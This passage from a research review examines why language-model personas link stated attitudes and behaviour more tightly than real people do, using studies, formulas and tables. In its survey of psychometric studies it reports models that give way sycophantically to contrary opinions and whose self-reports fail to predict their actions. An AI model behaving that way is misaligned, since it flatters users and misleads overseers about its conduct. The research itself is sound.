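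The fall in the attitude score shows a problem with using one instruction for both kinds of question. One persona, asked whether it was extremely motivated to keep its accounts safe, answered 5, the top score, under the ordinary prompt. Under the new prompt it answered 3 and explained that it balanced security with convenience. Real people tend to give the idealistic answer on a questionnaire and then make the convenient choice. The new prompt made personas more practical in both their questionnaire answers and their choices, which can improve the choices but remove some of the level gap that a realistic simulation should show.

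## Simulations in which stated beliefs fail to predict actions

In the climate and misinformation studies, simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people did. But other researchers report that language models' stated beliefs, values or intentions poorly predict their later choices. These results count against any general claim that simulated people are too consistent, although several of the studies don't test simulated people's attitudes. Some compare a model's predictions of how certain kinds of people will act with how its personas behave, and others give the model a questionnaire about itself without assigning it a persona.

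### Robbing the guarded beach

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, compared personas' beliefs with human results. Their data came from a game in which 929 American adults played robbers choosing between two beaches. A queen had announced where she had put new security measures, though the announcement might be false. Each player gave the probability that the measures protected only the first beach, only the second, or both, and then robbed one beach or gave up. A robbery at a protected beach had a 30 per cent chance of success, and players could earn a bonus that depended on the outcome.

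The researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, each player's demographic details and had it play the same game. Among players who had singled out one beach as the most likely to be protected, 24.7 per cent of the people robbed that beach, compared with nearly all of the personas. The model could not have learned the human results in training, because nobody had yet released the data.

By this measure the personas had a far larger gap than people. They robbed the beach they thought was protected nearly 100 per cent of the time, whereas tossing a coin would have led them there about half the time. If the personas differed in which beach they thought was protected, their beliefs predicted their choices almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues don't establish why. The treasure was worth the same to the robber at either beach, so a richer prize can't explain it. Perhaps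 the model took the queen's protection as a hint about where a robber ought to go.

The personas also varied much less than the human players. They gave 19 different combinations of the three probabilities, compared with 340 among the players, and no persona gave up.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on some of the human answers. Training on the answers of about 30 people, a quarter of the players in one of the experiment's eight treatment groups, cut the rate by more than half. Training on a quarter of the players from all eight groups cut it to 23.8 or 24.4 per cent, depending on how the researchers drew the sample, and both figures are almost exactly the human rate.

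The match did not extend to the relationships behind the rate. The original study used regressions to test, among other things, whether players' beliefs predicted their giving up and their choice of beach to rob. Of the 22 coefficients, 13 were statistically significant in the human data. The table shows how many of these each version of the model reproduced with the right sign, and how often it produced a significant result where the human data had none.

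| Version of GPT-4.1 | Human findings reproduced | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Fine-tuned on all eight groups, random sample | 7 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| Fine-tuned on all eight groups, sample balanced by ethnicity | 9 of 13 | 6 of 9 |
| Fine-tuned on four groups, sample balanced by ethnicity | 10 of 13 | 3 of 9 |

The unmodified model has fewer coefficients because a regression on giving up is impossible when no persona gives up. It also produced four significant results in the opposite direction from the human ones. Some misses are expected, since a second sample of people would not reproduce all 13 findings either. But the versions that matched the human rate most closely still produced four to six false findings out of a possible nine.

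A simulation can therefore match the size of the human gap without reproducing its pattern. If a random quarter of the personas had robbed the beach they thought protected, the rate would have been right, but the simulation would have contained no information about which people act against their beliefs or when.

### Agents that talk themselves into agreement

Personas can also depart from their attitudes in conversation. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) gave simulated Americans a short survey about a topic, such as taxes or whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi, and asked nine questions about how readily they change their minds. They then paired the personas for a discussion, and a separate language model scored how far each pair agreed, from 1 to 5. The study compares the personas' own attitudes with what they say to each other.

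The pattern of agreement between personas broadly looked like that between people. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, average agreement fell from 3.76 between personas with identical preferences to 1.90 between those whose preferences differed most. Pairs who were more open to persuasion also agreed more.

The pattern did not hold in some cases. Pairs of personas who both strongly liked something reached an average agreement of about 4.8, but pairs who both strongly disliked it reached only 2.6. Telling both personas to take a firm stance raised agreement between opponents by 0.20, when it should have lowered it. Among pairs with opposite preferences, the least open agreed the most. Of nine models, five passed one broad test and seven passed the other, but no more than one passed any of the four detailed tests.

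Mooney and colleagues had no human conversations to compare these with. They took their expectations from psychological theories, such as the idea that a shared dislike unites people as much as a shared liking. The scoring model may also explain part of the results, since it could misclassify two people complaining about taxes as disagreeing. Still, most of these results would follow if personas drifted towards agreement whatever their views. Li and Ji's personas had no conversation partner, so such a drift could not have weakened the link between their beliefs and their actions.

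*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) also found a gap between reported and observed behaviour in simulated students. Models told only "You are a student" reported moderate signs of ADHD on a questionnaire, but observers saw only slightly raised ADHD-like behaviour. The comparison is between averages, so it doesn't show whether the personas who reported more signs also showed more.

### What a model expects of people

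Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) used the trust game in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and returns as much of it as they like. Before any role-play, the researchers asked a model how traits such as age or education would affect the amount people send. They then had the model play the first player as 50 personas and compared its predictions with what the personas sent.

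The "beliefs" in this study are therefore the model's expectations about people. An old woman who thinks that older people are generous, but isn't generous herself, has predicted her own behaviour poorly rather than failed to act on an attitude.

The models estimated how many dollars each group would send. The table shows rank correlations between the predicted and simulated order of the groups within a trait, for example which age group sent the most. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

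| Trait | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Political views | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Highest degree | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Median of nine traits | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

All three models predicted a far larger effect of openness than their personas showed, even where they got the order right. Openness accounted for about 55 percentage points more of the variation in giving in the predictions than in the simulations. A model's explicit account of how people behave can thus be much tidier than its role-play. This fits Li and Ji's finding that belief and action became more closely linked when the model first reasoned through a theory.

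The individual correlations are noisy. The fifty personas are split into several groups with few in each, so chance affects which group sends the most. A trait with only two groups, such as citizenship, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. Because the study had no human players, it can't show whether the expectations or the role-play came closer to human behaviour.

Mannekote and colleagues also put the predictions into the role-play prompt. When the prompt contained the model's own predictions, the median correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When it contained a slightly altered set, the personas followed it poorly, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08. Researchers who know how a trait affects real people therefore can't rely on a model to apply that knowledge when they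 state it in the prompt.

#### Accuracy on opinions and on choices

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, use "value-action gap" in another sense, to mean the difference between how well models predict people's opinions and how well they predict people's choices. They tested 45 models on SimBench, a collection of 20 data sets. For each question, a model predicts what share of a group of people picked each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than assuming an even split across the answers scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8. Models did best on surveys of opinions and self-descriptions, and worse on risky gambles and moral dilemmas, where people had to choose what to do.

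Hu and colleagues found lower accuracy on choices than on opinions, which they interpret as large-scale evidence that models' values and actions diverge. However, the benchmark scores each question separately for a whole group, so it doesn't measure the correlation between an individual's attitude and behaviour.

The results don't divide neatly between opinions and choices either. Models also did very badly on a questionnaire about manipulative personality traits and on ratings of jokes, neither of which records an action. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable and safe makes it harder for them to simulate people with unwelcome traits or beliefs.

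*PrivacySIM* (2026) asked models to predict real users' privacy behaviour from descriptions of them. On average, the users' stated attitudes to privacy were not the most useful information. *PrivacySIM* attributes this to the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy and then give their data away. If so, the gap is in the human data, and a faithful simulation ought to reproduce it. But given users' past experiences and attitudes, the best model was right only 40.4 per cent of the time across the five studies, so the attitudes may have been less useful because the models used them poorly.

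### Questionnaires with no one to play

Other researchers ask whether a model acts on its own stated values. Its answers to a questionnaire could help predict its choices even if it has no stable values of its own.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in settings such as health in Nigeria or politics in the United States. In separate prompts, the models chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers scored how well the actions matched the stated values using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at about 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowest, at about 0.18.

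These F1 scores make the mismatch look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's stated value and chosen action matched in 85 per cent of cases. Its F1 score is lower, probably because F1 counts a match only when the model rejects a value both times, and GPT-4o-mini rejected few values. As Wang and colleagues point out, the study also has no human benchmark, so we don't know whether people's answers to the same questions would match more or less often.

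In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) supply such a benchmark. They gave ten models and 47 Americans a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and benevolence, then presented them with dilemmas based on Reddit posts, in which each answer expressed a different value. The importance models gave a value correlated at 0.32 with how often they chose answers expressing it. For people, the correlation was 0.41.

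The correlations that make this gap look nearly human in size are calculated across the ten values, not across people. They show whether the values that rank high on the questionnaire also rank high in the dilemmas. With only ten values, a change in one or two could account for the difference between 0.32 and 0.41. The people were choosing advice in hypothetical situations too, so the comparison involves no observed behaviour.

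The models varied much less than people did in their choices. Every pair of models chose almost identically across the dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Ten models this similar can have an average gap like the human one without reproducing how people differ in following their values. Playing a role did not help the models act on a value. They picked the matching action slightly less often when told to be someone who held the value than when simply told to find that action.

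#### Broad traits and particular tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a personality questionnaire and then tasks that measured behaviours such as risk-taking, stereotyping and sycophancy (giving way to another person's opinion). Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, at 82 per cent.

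Han and colleagues also told the models to be especially agreeable. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but the models hardly became more likely to give way. This is closer to a persona test, although the persona was a personality trait rather than a description of a real person.

Weak links between traits and actions are less surprising than the title suggests. Traits such as agreeableness describe how people behave across many situations, and in people they rarely correlate above 0.20 with any particular act. By the compatibility principle, a questionnaire about the task itself should predict behaviour in that task much better.

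### One conversation or two

Several of the same researchers tested this in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), and revised the earlier conclusion. They asked 11 models about particular ways of doing a task, such as whether the models intended to use their own judgement or defer when uncertain. The models then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

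The main experiment used no personas. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and general instructions, and asked about two contrasting policies each time. The correlations therefore describe how one model's answers and actions vary together across settings and policies, and are only loosely comparable with correlations across people. In the table, the self-report measures an attitude for the honesty task and an intention for the other tasks.

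| Task | What the model did | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Rated its confidence in factual answers, then rated it again on review | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after seeing a contrary opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | Chose how many cards to turn over for gains or losses | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Matched social groups with good or bad attributes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

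In the same conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, within the range that reviews report for people's intentions and behaviour. Broad personality traits reached no more than 0.07 on those tasks under the same conditions, so the choice of questionnaire explains much of the earlier failure.

In the sycophancy test, models that had already answered questions about independent judgement in the same conversation almost never gave way to a contrary opinion. In a fresh conversation, some of the same models gave way at least three-quarters of the time, though their self-reports changed much less. The questionnaire had acted as an instruction, which the models followed as long as it was in the conversation.

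The negative correlations for implicit bias may result from how the actions were scored. Kocielnik and colleagues liken them to people showing more prejudice when they try to suppress it. But they scored each action by how well it fitted the policy, which was either to sort without bias or to sort quickly by intuition. A model that endorses the first policy and makes the same stereotyped associations under both will get a negative correlation, even if stronger intentions never go with more bias. When the researchers compared the raw scores for matched pairs of policies, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16.

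#### Steadier words, unchanged behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 30 personas, each a short description of a character. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but they did not make behaviour match those self-reports. Across separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy, and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. The nine models that had shown no reliable positive link across conversations still showed none.

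Within the questionnaire, by contrast, the answers were too consistent. With personas, attitudes correlated with intentions at about 0.8 whether or not the task followed in the same conversation, compared with 0.49 in humans. The design may explain part of the difference, because approving of one policy and rejecting the other moves attitude and intention together. Even so, attitude and intention appear to have been too closely linked in the same personas, with almost no link between intention and action on sycophancy.

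The studies seem to disagree, perhaps partly because they measured different kinds of behaviour. In the misinformation and climate studies, the simulated "behaviour" was an answer about a person. In the sycophancy task, the model was presented with an opinion and had to resist it or give in, and that pressure could override its questionnaire answers.

Using separate conversations doesn't always weaken the link between stated beliefs and actions. Li and Ji used them and still found the link too strong, perhaps because both prompts contained the same detailed profile. A short character description may provide little information about whether someone will give way in an argument.

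The effect of asking the questions in separate conversations also differs between models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average correlation across tasks rose from 0.38 in one conversation to 0.66 across two. For Qwen3 235B, it fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A researcher who tested Qwen only in a single conversation would conclude that its self-reports predict its behaviour better than people's intentions usually predict theirs.

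## Why simulated answers can correlate more strongly than human ones

A simulation can overstate the correlation between attitudes and behaviour even when it correctly predicts the average attitude and behaviour of every type of person. Two people with the same profile often think and act differently, and these differences usually weaken the correlation. A model that gives both people the typical answer for their profile removes these differences. What models learn from text and how researchers prompt them may strengthen the correlation further.

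### What a profile cannot predict

Take everyone who shares one profile, say 39-year-old American men with a college education and conservative views. Statisticians call their average answer the conditional mean. Each man's own answer differs from it, and these individual differences are the residual variation. We can write both measures this way:

attitude = average attitude for the profile + individual difference

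behaviour = average behaviour for the profile + individual difference

R² is the share of a measure's variance that comes from the first part, the profile average. The correlation across people then has two sources:

human correlation = *c* × √(R² of attitude × R² of behaviour) + *d* × √((1 − R² of attitude) × (1 − R² of behaviour))

Here *c* is the correlation between the two profile averages, and *d* is the correlation between the two individual differences. The formula has no other terms because individual differences average zero within every profile, which makes them uncorrelated with the profile averages.

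Suppose the individual differences are unrelated, so that *d* is zero. A man who worries about the climate more than the average for his profile is then no more likely than other men with that profile to sit through a dull task. If the profile averages correlate at 0.9, and the profile explains 30 per cent of the variance in attitude and 5 per cent of the variance in behaviour, the correlation among people is 0.9 × √(0.30 × 0.05), or 0.11. A model that returns only the profile averages produces a correlation of 0.9.

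This invented simulation is right about every group. Groups that worry more act slightly more, but differences between individuals almost hide this pattern among real people. The square root has the same role here as it does for measurement error, with R² in place of reliability. Unlike measurement error, however, much of the residual variation is real and comes from things like patience, habit and free time.

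The mechanism can also make the simulated correlation too weak. If the profile averages correlated at only 0.2 and the individual differences at 0.5, the same R² values would give a correlation of 0.43 among people and 0.2 in the simulation.

In the misinformation surveys, individual differences in belief and in sharing are clearly related. In the health survey by Choi and colleagues, the profile predicted 7 per cent of the variation in belief and 19 per cent of the variation in sharing, though a more flexible regression might find that it predicts somewhat more. With these figures, the profile averages would have contributed less than 0.12 to the human correlation of 0.61 even if they had correlated perfectly. Most of the rest must arise because, among people with similar profiles, those who believe a claim more are also more willing to share it. The simulated correlation of 0.93 mostly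 reflects differences between profiles, so it is not just an enlarged version of the human correlation, which mostly reflects differences among people with similar profiles.

A rough calculation for the climate data suggests how much this mechanism could raise the correlation. In Todorova and colleagues' analysis, 19 facts about participants explained 57 per cent of the variation in belief and 10 per cent of the variation in pages completed. If the remaining individual differences in belief and pages completed were unrelated, a human correlation of 0.11 would imply a correlation of about 0.46 between the profile averages. That is close to the simulated correlations of 0.39 with the plain prompt and 0.49 with similar people's answers, but well below the 0.75 with the theory prompt. The comparison is loose because the analysis covered only some of the participants and used different facts from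 the simulated profiles.

### Putting the missing variation back

Statisticians face the same problem when survey answers are missing. Suppose savings correlate with income at 0.5, but a random half of respondents leave the savings question blank. Regression imputation fills each blank with the amount predicted from that person's income. The filled-in amounts lie exactly on the regression line, so the correlation in the completed data rises from 0.5 to 0.63.

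Filling every blank with the overall average instead biases correlations towards zero, according to a workshop handout by NSC R (2022). In the savings example, the correlation would fall to 0.35. The inflation therefore comes from replacing people's answers with predictions based on something that also predicts the other measure.

The textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* lists regression imputation among its ad hoc solutions, followed by stochastic regression imputation, which adds a random residual to each prediction. Residuals of the right size restore the savings correlation to 0.5. A persona simulation resembles regression imputation without residuals, applied to a survey in which everyone's attitude and behaviour are both missing. But an imputation model is fitted to the answers of people who did respond, whereas a language model's predictions may be wrong as well as too uniform.

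In the invented example, the profile averages correlate at 0.9. The table shows what happens when a researcher adds random, unrelated residuals to both simulated answers.

| Share of the human residual variation added | Attitude explained by the profile | Behaviour explained by the profile | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 12% | 78% | 30% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 46% | 10% | 0.19 |
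| All | 30% | 5% | 0.11 |

Even a small amount of residual variation halves the correlation, because the profile explains so little of behaviour that modest residuals outweigh its effect. But if people's residuals for attitude and behaviour are related, as they are for believing and sharing false claims, drawing the two separately makes the correlation too low. The researcher has to draw them as a pair, for example by copying both from one real person with a similar profile.

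Adding randomness to a persona's answers lowers the correlations between them, but it can also make the persona less consistent than a real person, who will mostly give the same answer if asked again a week later. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested this with political opinions in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. In three American surveys, simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Common remedies, such as more random sampling or instructions to avoid following a party line, weakened the correlations, but mostly by making each persona less consistent. With one model, Qwen, the personas' answers were only 33 to 59 per cent as stable as those of people asked twice, ten days apart. When the researchers made these personas answer more consistently, the correlations became too strong again.

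Their alternative gives each persona lasting quirks, such as being more liberal on taxes than most people who share its general politics. With Qwen, this made the personas 95 per cent as stable as people. The total error in the correlations was 1.68, compared with 2.24 to 2.54 for ordinary personas adjusted to be about as stable as people, and 1.10 between two samples of real people. The quirks thus removed much of the excess, but not all.

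Random sampling can still supply some of the variation specific to each question. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained small models to answer personality questions from five trait scores, and drew each answer from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. On questions not used in training, the simulated answers grouped into the five traits about twice as faithfully as those from ordinary persona prompts. The models were also trained on the answers of 15,775 people, so sampling alone may not account for the gain.

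### Evidence from 14,000 matched respondents

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models remove residual variation. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile gave one real respondent's country, nine facts about their life, such as age and health, and their ratings of 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions about matters such as trust, immigration and climate change, with a separate conversation for each question. The researchers used regressions to measure how much of the variation in answers the profile explained.

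| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the profile (total human variation = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variation left unexplained, on the same scale | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Effective dimensions across the 15 answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The number of effective dimensions measures how independently the answers vary. It would be 15 if no two answers were correlated and 1 if all of them were perfectly correlated. The figures imply that two answers typically correlate at about 0.20 in people and between 0.36 and 0.38 in the simulations, ignoring sign. The simulated answers are therefore more strongly correlated than the human ones, as the mechanism predicts.

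The increase is smaller than the simplest version of the formula would give. The profile explained 70 per cent of the variation in Gemini's answers and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's, between three and four times the human share. If individual differences were unrelated and the profile averages were as closely correlated in the models as in humans, the correlations should have grown by a similar factor, but they did not quite double. Either part of the human correlation comes from individual differences, or the models' profile averages are less closely related than the human ones.

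Repeating a question does not give the model's answers the variation found in human ones. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini every question three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the human residual variation. Measurement error is also unlikely to explain the gap between people and the model, because noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

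#### Too much weight on the obvious clue

The models' answers correlated with the human profile averages, as estimated by a regression, at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. If the models had simply returned those averages, the correlation would have been 1. Their answers correlated with the matched person's own answers at only 0.28 and 0.26, whereas the regression's predictions correlated with those answers at 0.44.

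One reason is that the models relied heavily on whichever value sounded most like the question. People's answers about how far they felt personally responsible for reducing climate change depended most on their country. Caring for nature accounted for 25 per cent of what the profile could predict in people's answers, and 62 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. For GPT-5-mini's answers about worry over climate change, the share was 70 per cent. When two answers depend on the same value, their profile averages become more alike, which raises *c* in the formula as well as R².

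Suchecki and Florès studied attitudes and self-descriptions but did not measure behaviour, so extending their result to behaviour is an inference. It is plausible because a model asked how many trees a nature lover would plant could use the same clue again. If the profile explained 73 per cent of both simulated attitude and simulated behaviour, the invented example would give a correlation of 0.66, against 0.11 in people. The distortion could be greater for behaviour than for attitudes, since profiles usually predict people's actions less well than their statements.

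### What models learn about why people act

Models may also exaggerate how closely the profile averages themselves are related, perhaps because writers often explain people's actions by their attitudes. The evidence for this is suggestive. Choi and colleagues examined 187 extracts from the open training data of one family of models. The extracts often mentioned a few familiar characteristics, such as trust in science, as did the models' written reasoning.

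The training extracts linked these characteristics to misinformation, rather than linking belief to sharing. This is better evidence that models base both answers on the same few facts than that they have learned that people act on their beliefs. The extracts also come from one model family's training data, so they cannot show what the other models in the study were trained on.

Models may assume that people are more rational than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with models from 2024 that used 9,831 choices between gambles. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the option that paid more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices correlated with that option at 0.94. The researchers suggest that editing removes mistakes and faulty logic from much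 of the training text. They also note that people expect others to be more rational than they are, so what they write may carry the same assumption.

The strength of this tendency varies across newer models and tasks. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

Simulating people as rational gamblers may not produce a tight link between attitude and behaviour. A rational person who worries about the climate might well skip a boring task that plants eight trees, because eight trees make almost no difference. A model that assumes people are rational would tighten the link only if it also treated planting trees as a sensible way to act on that worry.

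### Post-training and step-by-step reasoning

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to be helpful and safe. This post-training can reduce the variety of its answers. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, in which training on human feedback produced less varied output than training on example answers. They also cite a 2026 study of American opinion surveys, in which models without post-training matched the spread of human answers better than their post-trained versions did.

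Less varied answers don't always correlate more strongly. With GPT-5-mini, 89 per cent of personas were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33 per cent of people, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. Post-training raises the correlation between attitudes and behaviour only if it removes more of the variation within profiles than between them, but Suchecki and Florès did not test models without post-training.

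The evidence on reasoning is more direct, because researchers have tested models with and without it. GPT-4o's predictions of choices between gambles correlated with the rational choice at 0.28 without reasoning and 0.94 with it. Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning made repeated answers identical in a sample of 1,000 decisions, even at a setting that normally lets answers vary. Reasoning can therefore make predictions follow a simple rule more closely and remove variation between repeated answers.

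Reasoning also raised the correlation between the predictions and people's actual choices from 0.48 to 0.61. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were erratic. A researcher who turned reasoning off to make personas less consistent might therefore also make them less accurate.

The climate study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Li and Ji tried a general instruction to reason step by step, but the full comparison included only the version with the theory.

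### Obstacles that differ between people

An obstacle that affects everyone equally can leave the correlation between attitudes and behaviour unchanged, as it did for the gardeners in case A, so the fact that personas can act without effort doesn't by itself explain their stronger correlation. Obstacles reliably weaken the correlation only when they differ between people in ways largely unrelated to their attitudes. Any such obstacles that the profile leaves out are part of the residual variation.

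Models do not always overestimate how much people will do. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, underestimated how many trees people would plant. A model can make this error and still overestimate how well people's attitudes predict who will act.

A general warning that habit and cost hold people back doesn't help with this, because it doesn't specify which personas they hold back most.

### How to tell the causes apart

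The causes can operate together, but they predict different results when a researcher changes one thing and keeps the profiles and questions the same.

| Possible cause | What to change or compare | Expected result if the cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Missing residual variation | Compare the model with regressions fitted to real people's attitudes and behaviour | The regressions' predictions correlate with each other more strongly than people's answers do |
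| Training text that explains acts by attitudes | Train the model further on records of what people with known attitudes did | The model's profile averages for attitude and behaviour become less alike |
| Assumed rationality | Tell the persona that the act will achieve almost nothing | Personas who care about the cause stop acting, and the link weakens |
| Post-training | Compare versions of one model before and after post-training | The earlier version varies more within profiles and links the answers less tightly |
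| Step-by-step reasoning | Compare no reasoning, free reasoning and reasoning through a theory | Free reasoning tightens the link even without the theory |
| Missing obstacles | Give all personas the same obstacle, then give each its own | Only the individual obstacles reliably weaken the link |

The regression comparison is a good place to start because it needs no new simulations. Li and Ji already fitted regressions to their human data, and the predictions for belief and action leave out residual variation. If those predictions correlate with each other at about 0.4, missing residual variation is enough to explain the result with the plain prompt. If they correlate much less strongly, the model must also be exaggerating how strongly the profiles relate to belief and action.

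For the other comparisons, researchers should ask every persona each question more than once. A model without post-training may show a weaker link between attitudes and behaviour just because its answers are erratic, and repeated answers would show whether its personas differ consistently.

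## When a tighter link is an error in the simulation

A simulation can link attitudes and behaviour more tightly than people do without being wrong. A fidelity error is a difference between the simulation's result and the human quantity a researcher is using it to estimate, and that quantity is often not the correlation between two survey scores.

### The case for a tighter link

The same person may answer a survey question differently a few weeks later. Bang and colleagues note that some political scientists attribute part of this instability to measurement error rather than to a lack of real opinions. If those political scientists are right, human surveys understate how closely attitudes and behaviour are related, and a simulation without such errors might be more accurate.

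A good forecast also leaves out individual differences that nobody can predict. Suppose a profile explains 10 per cent of the variance in what people do. The forecast with the smallest squared error gives everyone the average for their profile, and its squared error is 90 per cent of the variance. Adding realistic random differences to the personas could restore the human correlation, but it would double the squared error to 180 per cent of the variance, because a persona's random differences would be unrelated to the real person's. A company that wants the best guess about each customer should prefer the averages, even though they produce an unrealistic correlation.

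A researcher may also care more about someone's general disposition than about a single act. A person who skips the tree-planting task because dinner is ready may protect the environment in many other ways. Adding up many acts raises the correlation between attitude and behaviour in humans, so a simulated score that reflects the general disposition should correlate more strongly with attitude than a single act does.

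### Whether noise explains the climate figures

We can test the noise argument by assuming that the simulated correlation between climate belief and tree planting is the true one, and that measurement error alone reduced it to the 0.11 that Li and Ji found among people. By the formula for measurement error, the product of the two measures' reliabilities must then equal (0.11 / simulated correlation)². The last column assumes that the belief scale has a reliability of 0.90.

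| Prompt | Simulated correlation | Reliabilities multiplied together | Reliability of the tree task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Similar people's answers | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Theory | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The calculation assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to people's true scores. If the errors tended to go in the same direction, they would have raised the human correlation, and the reliabilities would have to be lower still. A reliability of 0.09 means that if the same people did the task twice under the same conditions, their two scores would correlate at 0.09.

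The task is far more reliable than that. Lange and Dewitte (2023), in *Validity and scope sensitivity of the Work for Environmental Protection Task*, gave a 15-page version to 1,175 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and South Africa. They repeatedly split the pages into halves and compared people's scores on each. The reliability was 0.92 overall and at least 0.90 in every country. The climate experiment had only eight pages, which would have a reliability of about 0.86 by the standard formula for shortened tests. Correcting for measurement error in both measures would then raise the human correlation from 0.11 to about 0.13.

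That estimate may overstate the task's reliability. Lange and Dewitte offered each page as a separate choice, whereas people in the climate experiment could stop for good at any point, so their decisions about different pages were less independent. People also did all the pages in one sitting, so a bad mood or a free evening would affect both halves alike. A researcher who counts such effects as noise needs to know how well scores agree from one day to another, which splitting the pages cannot measure.

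However, the reliability must be at least about 0.10. In Todorova and colleagues' analysis, 19 facts about people and their countries predicted 10 per cent of the variation in pages completed, and facts such as age cannot predict random error. At exactly 0.10, the corrected human correlation would be 0.37, well below the 0.49 and 0.75 in the table but very close to 0.39. But the reliability would be that low only if the 19 facts captured everything lasting about a person that affects how many pages they complete, and they did not include patience, for example.

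#### One task or a general disposition

The argument about dispositions is stronger, at least for the plain prompt. *Limited overlap among behavioral tasks, pro-environmental propensity, and carbon footprint* (2024), a study of 575 residents of England, found that performance on the task was only weakly related to performance on another task with environmental consequences, and unrelated to people's carbon footprints. The number of pages someone completes is therefore a poor indicator of how they treat the environment in general.

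Lange and Dewitte also used a 50-item questionnaire about everyday environmental behaviour. Belief in climate change correlated with this broad measure at 0.26, and with the task at about 0.03. Correcting the 0.26 for measurement error raises it to about 0.32. If we read the simulated score as a general tendency to protect the environment, 0.39 is not clearly too high, but 0.75 still is. The comparison is rough because it relies on self-reports from a different sample.

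But GPT-4o-mini had to predict a number of trees, and Li and Ji compared its answer with the number a real person had earned. A researcher cannot treat the score as a count of trees when checking the average and as a general disposition when checking the correlation.

### The conditions for calling it an error

A tighter link between belief and action is an error only if the link matters for the researcher's purpose. It matters to a charity deciding whom to invite to plant trees, but not to someone who wants only a country's average belief in climate change. In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) divided the control group of the climate experiment into a more liberal and a more conservative half within each country. The liberal half averaged 80.7 on belief and the conservative half 74.2, but the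 two halves completed almost the same number of pages, 5.02 and 5.09. A charity that relied on personas that act on their beliefs might not invite the conservatives, who would have planted about as many trees as the liberals.

The human comparison must also involve the same kind of people, the same act and the same way of asking. Even the order of two questions can greatly change the correlation between their answers. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, cite a 1991 study in which people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it. The ratings correlated at about 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when it came second. A simulated correlation of 0.67 would therefore be far too high if the general question came first, even though it would be right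 for the reverse order.

In the climate study, people answered in one survey, while the models answered in separate conversations. This difference should have made the people's answers more consistent, rather than the personas'.

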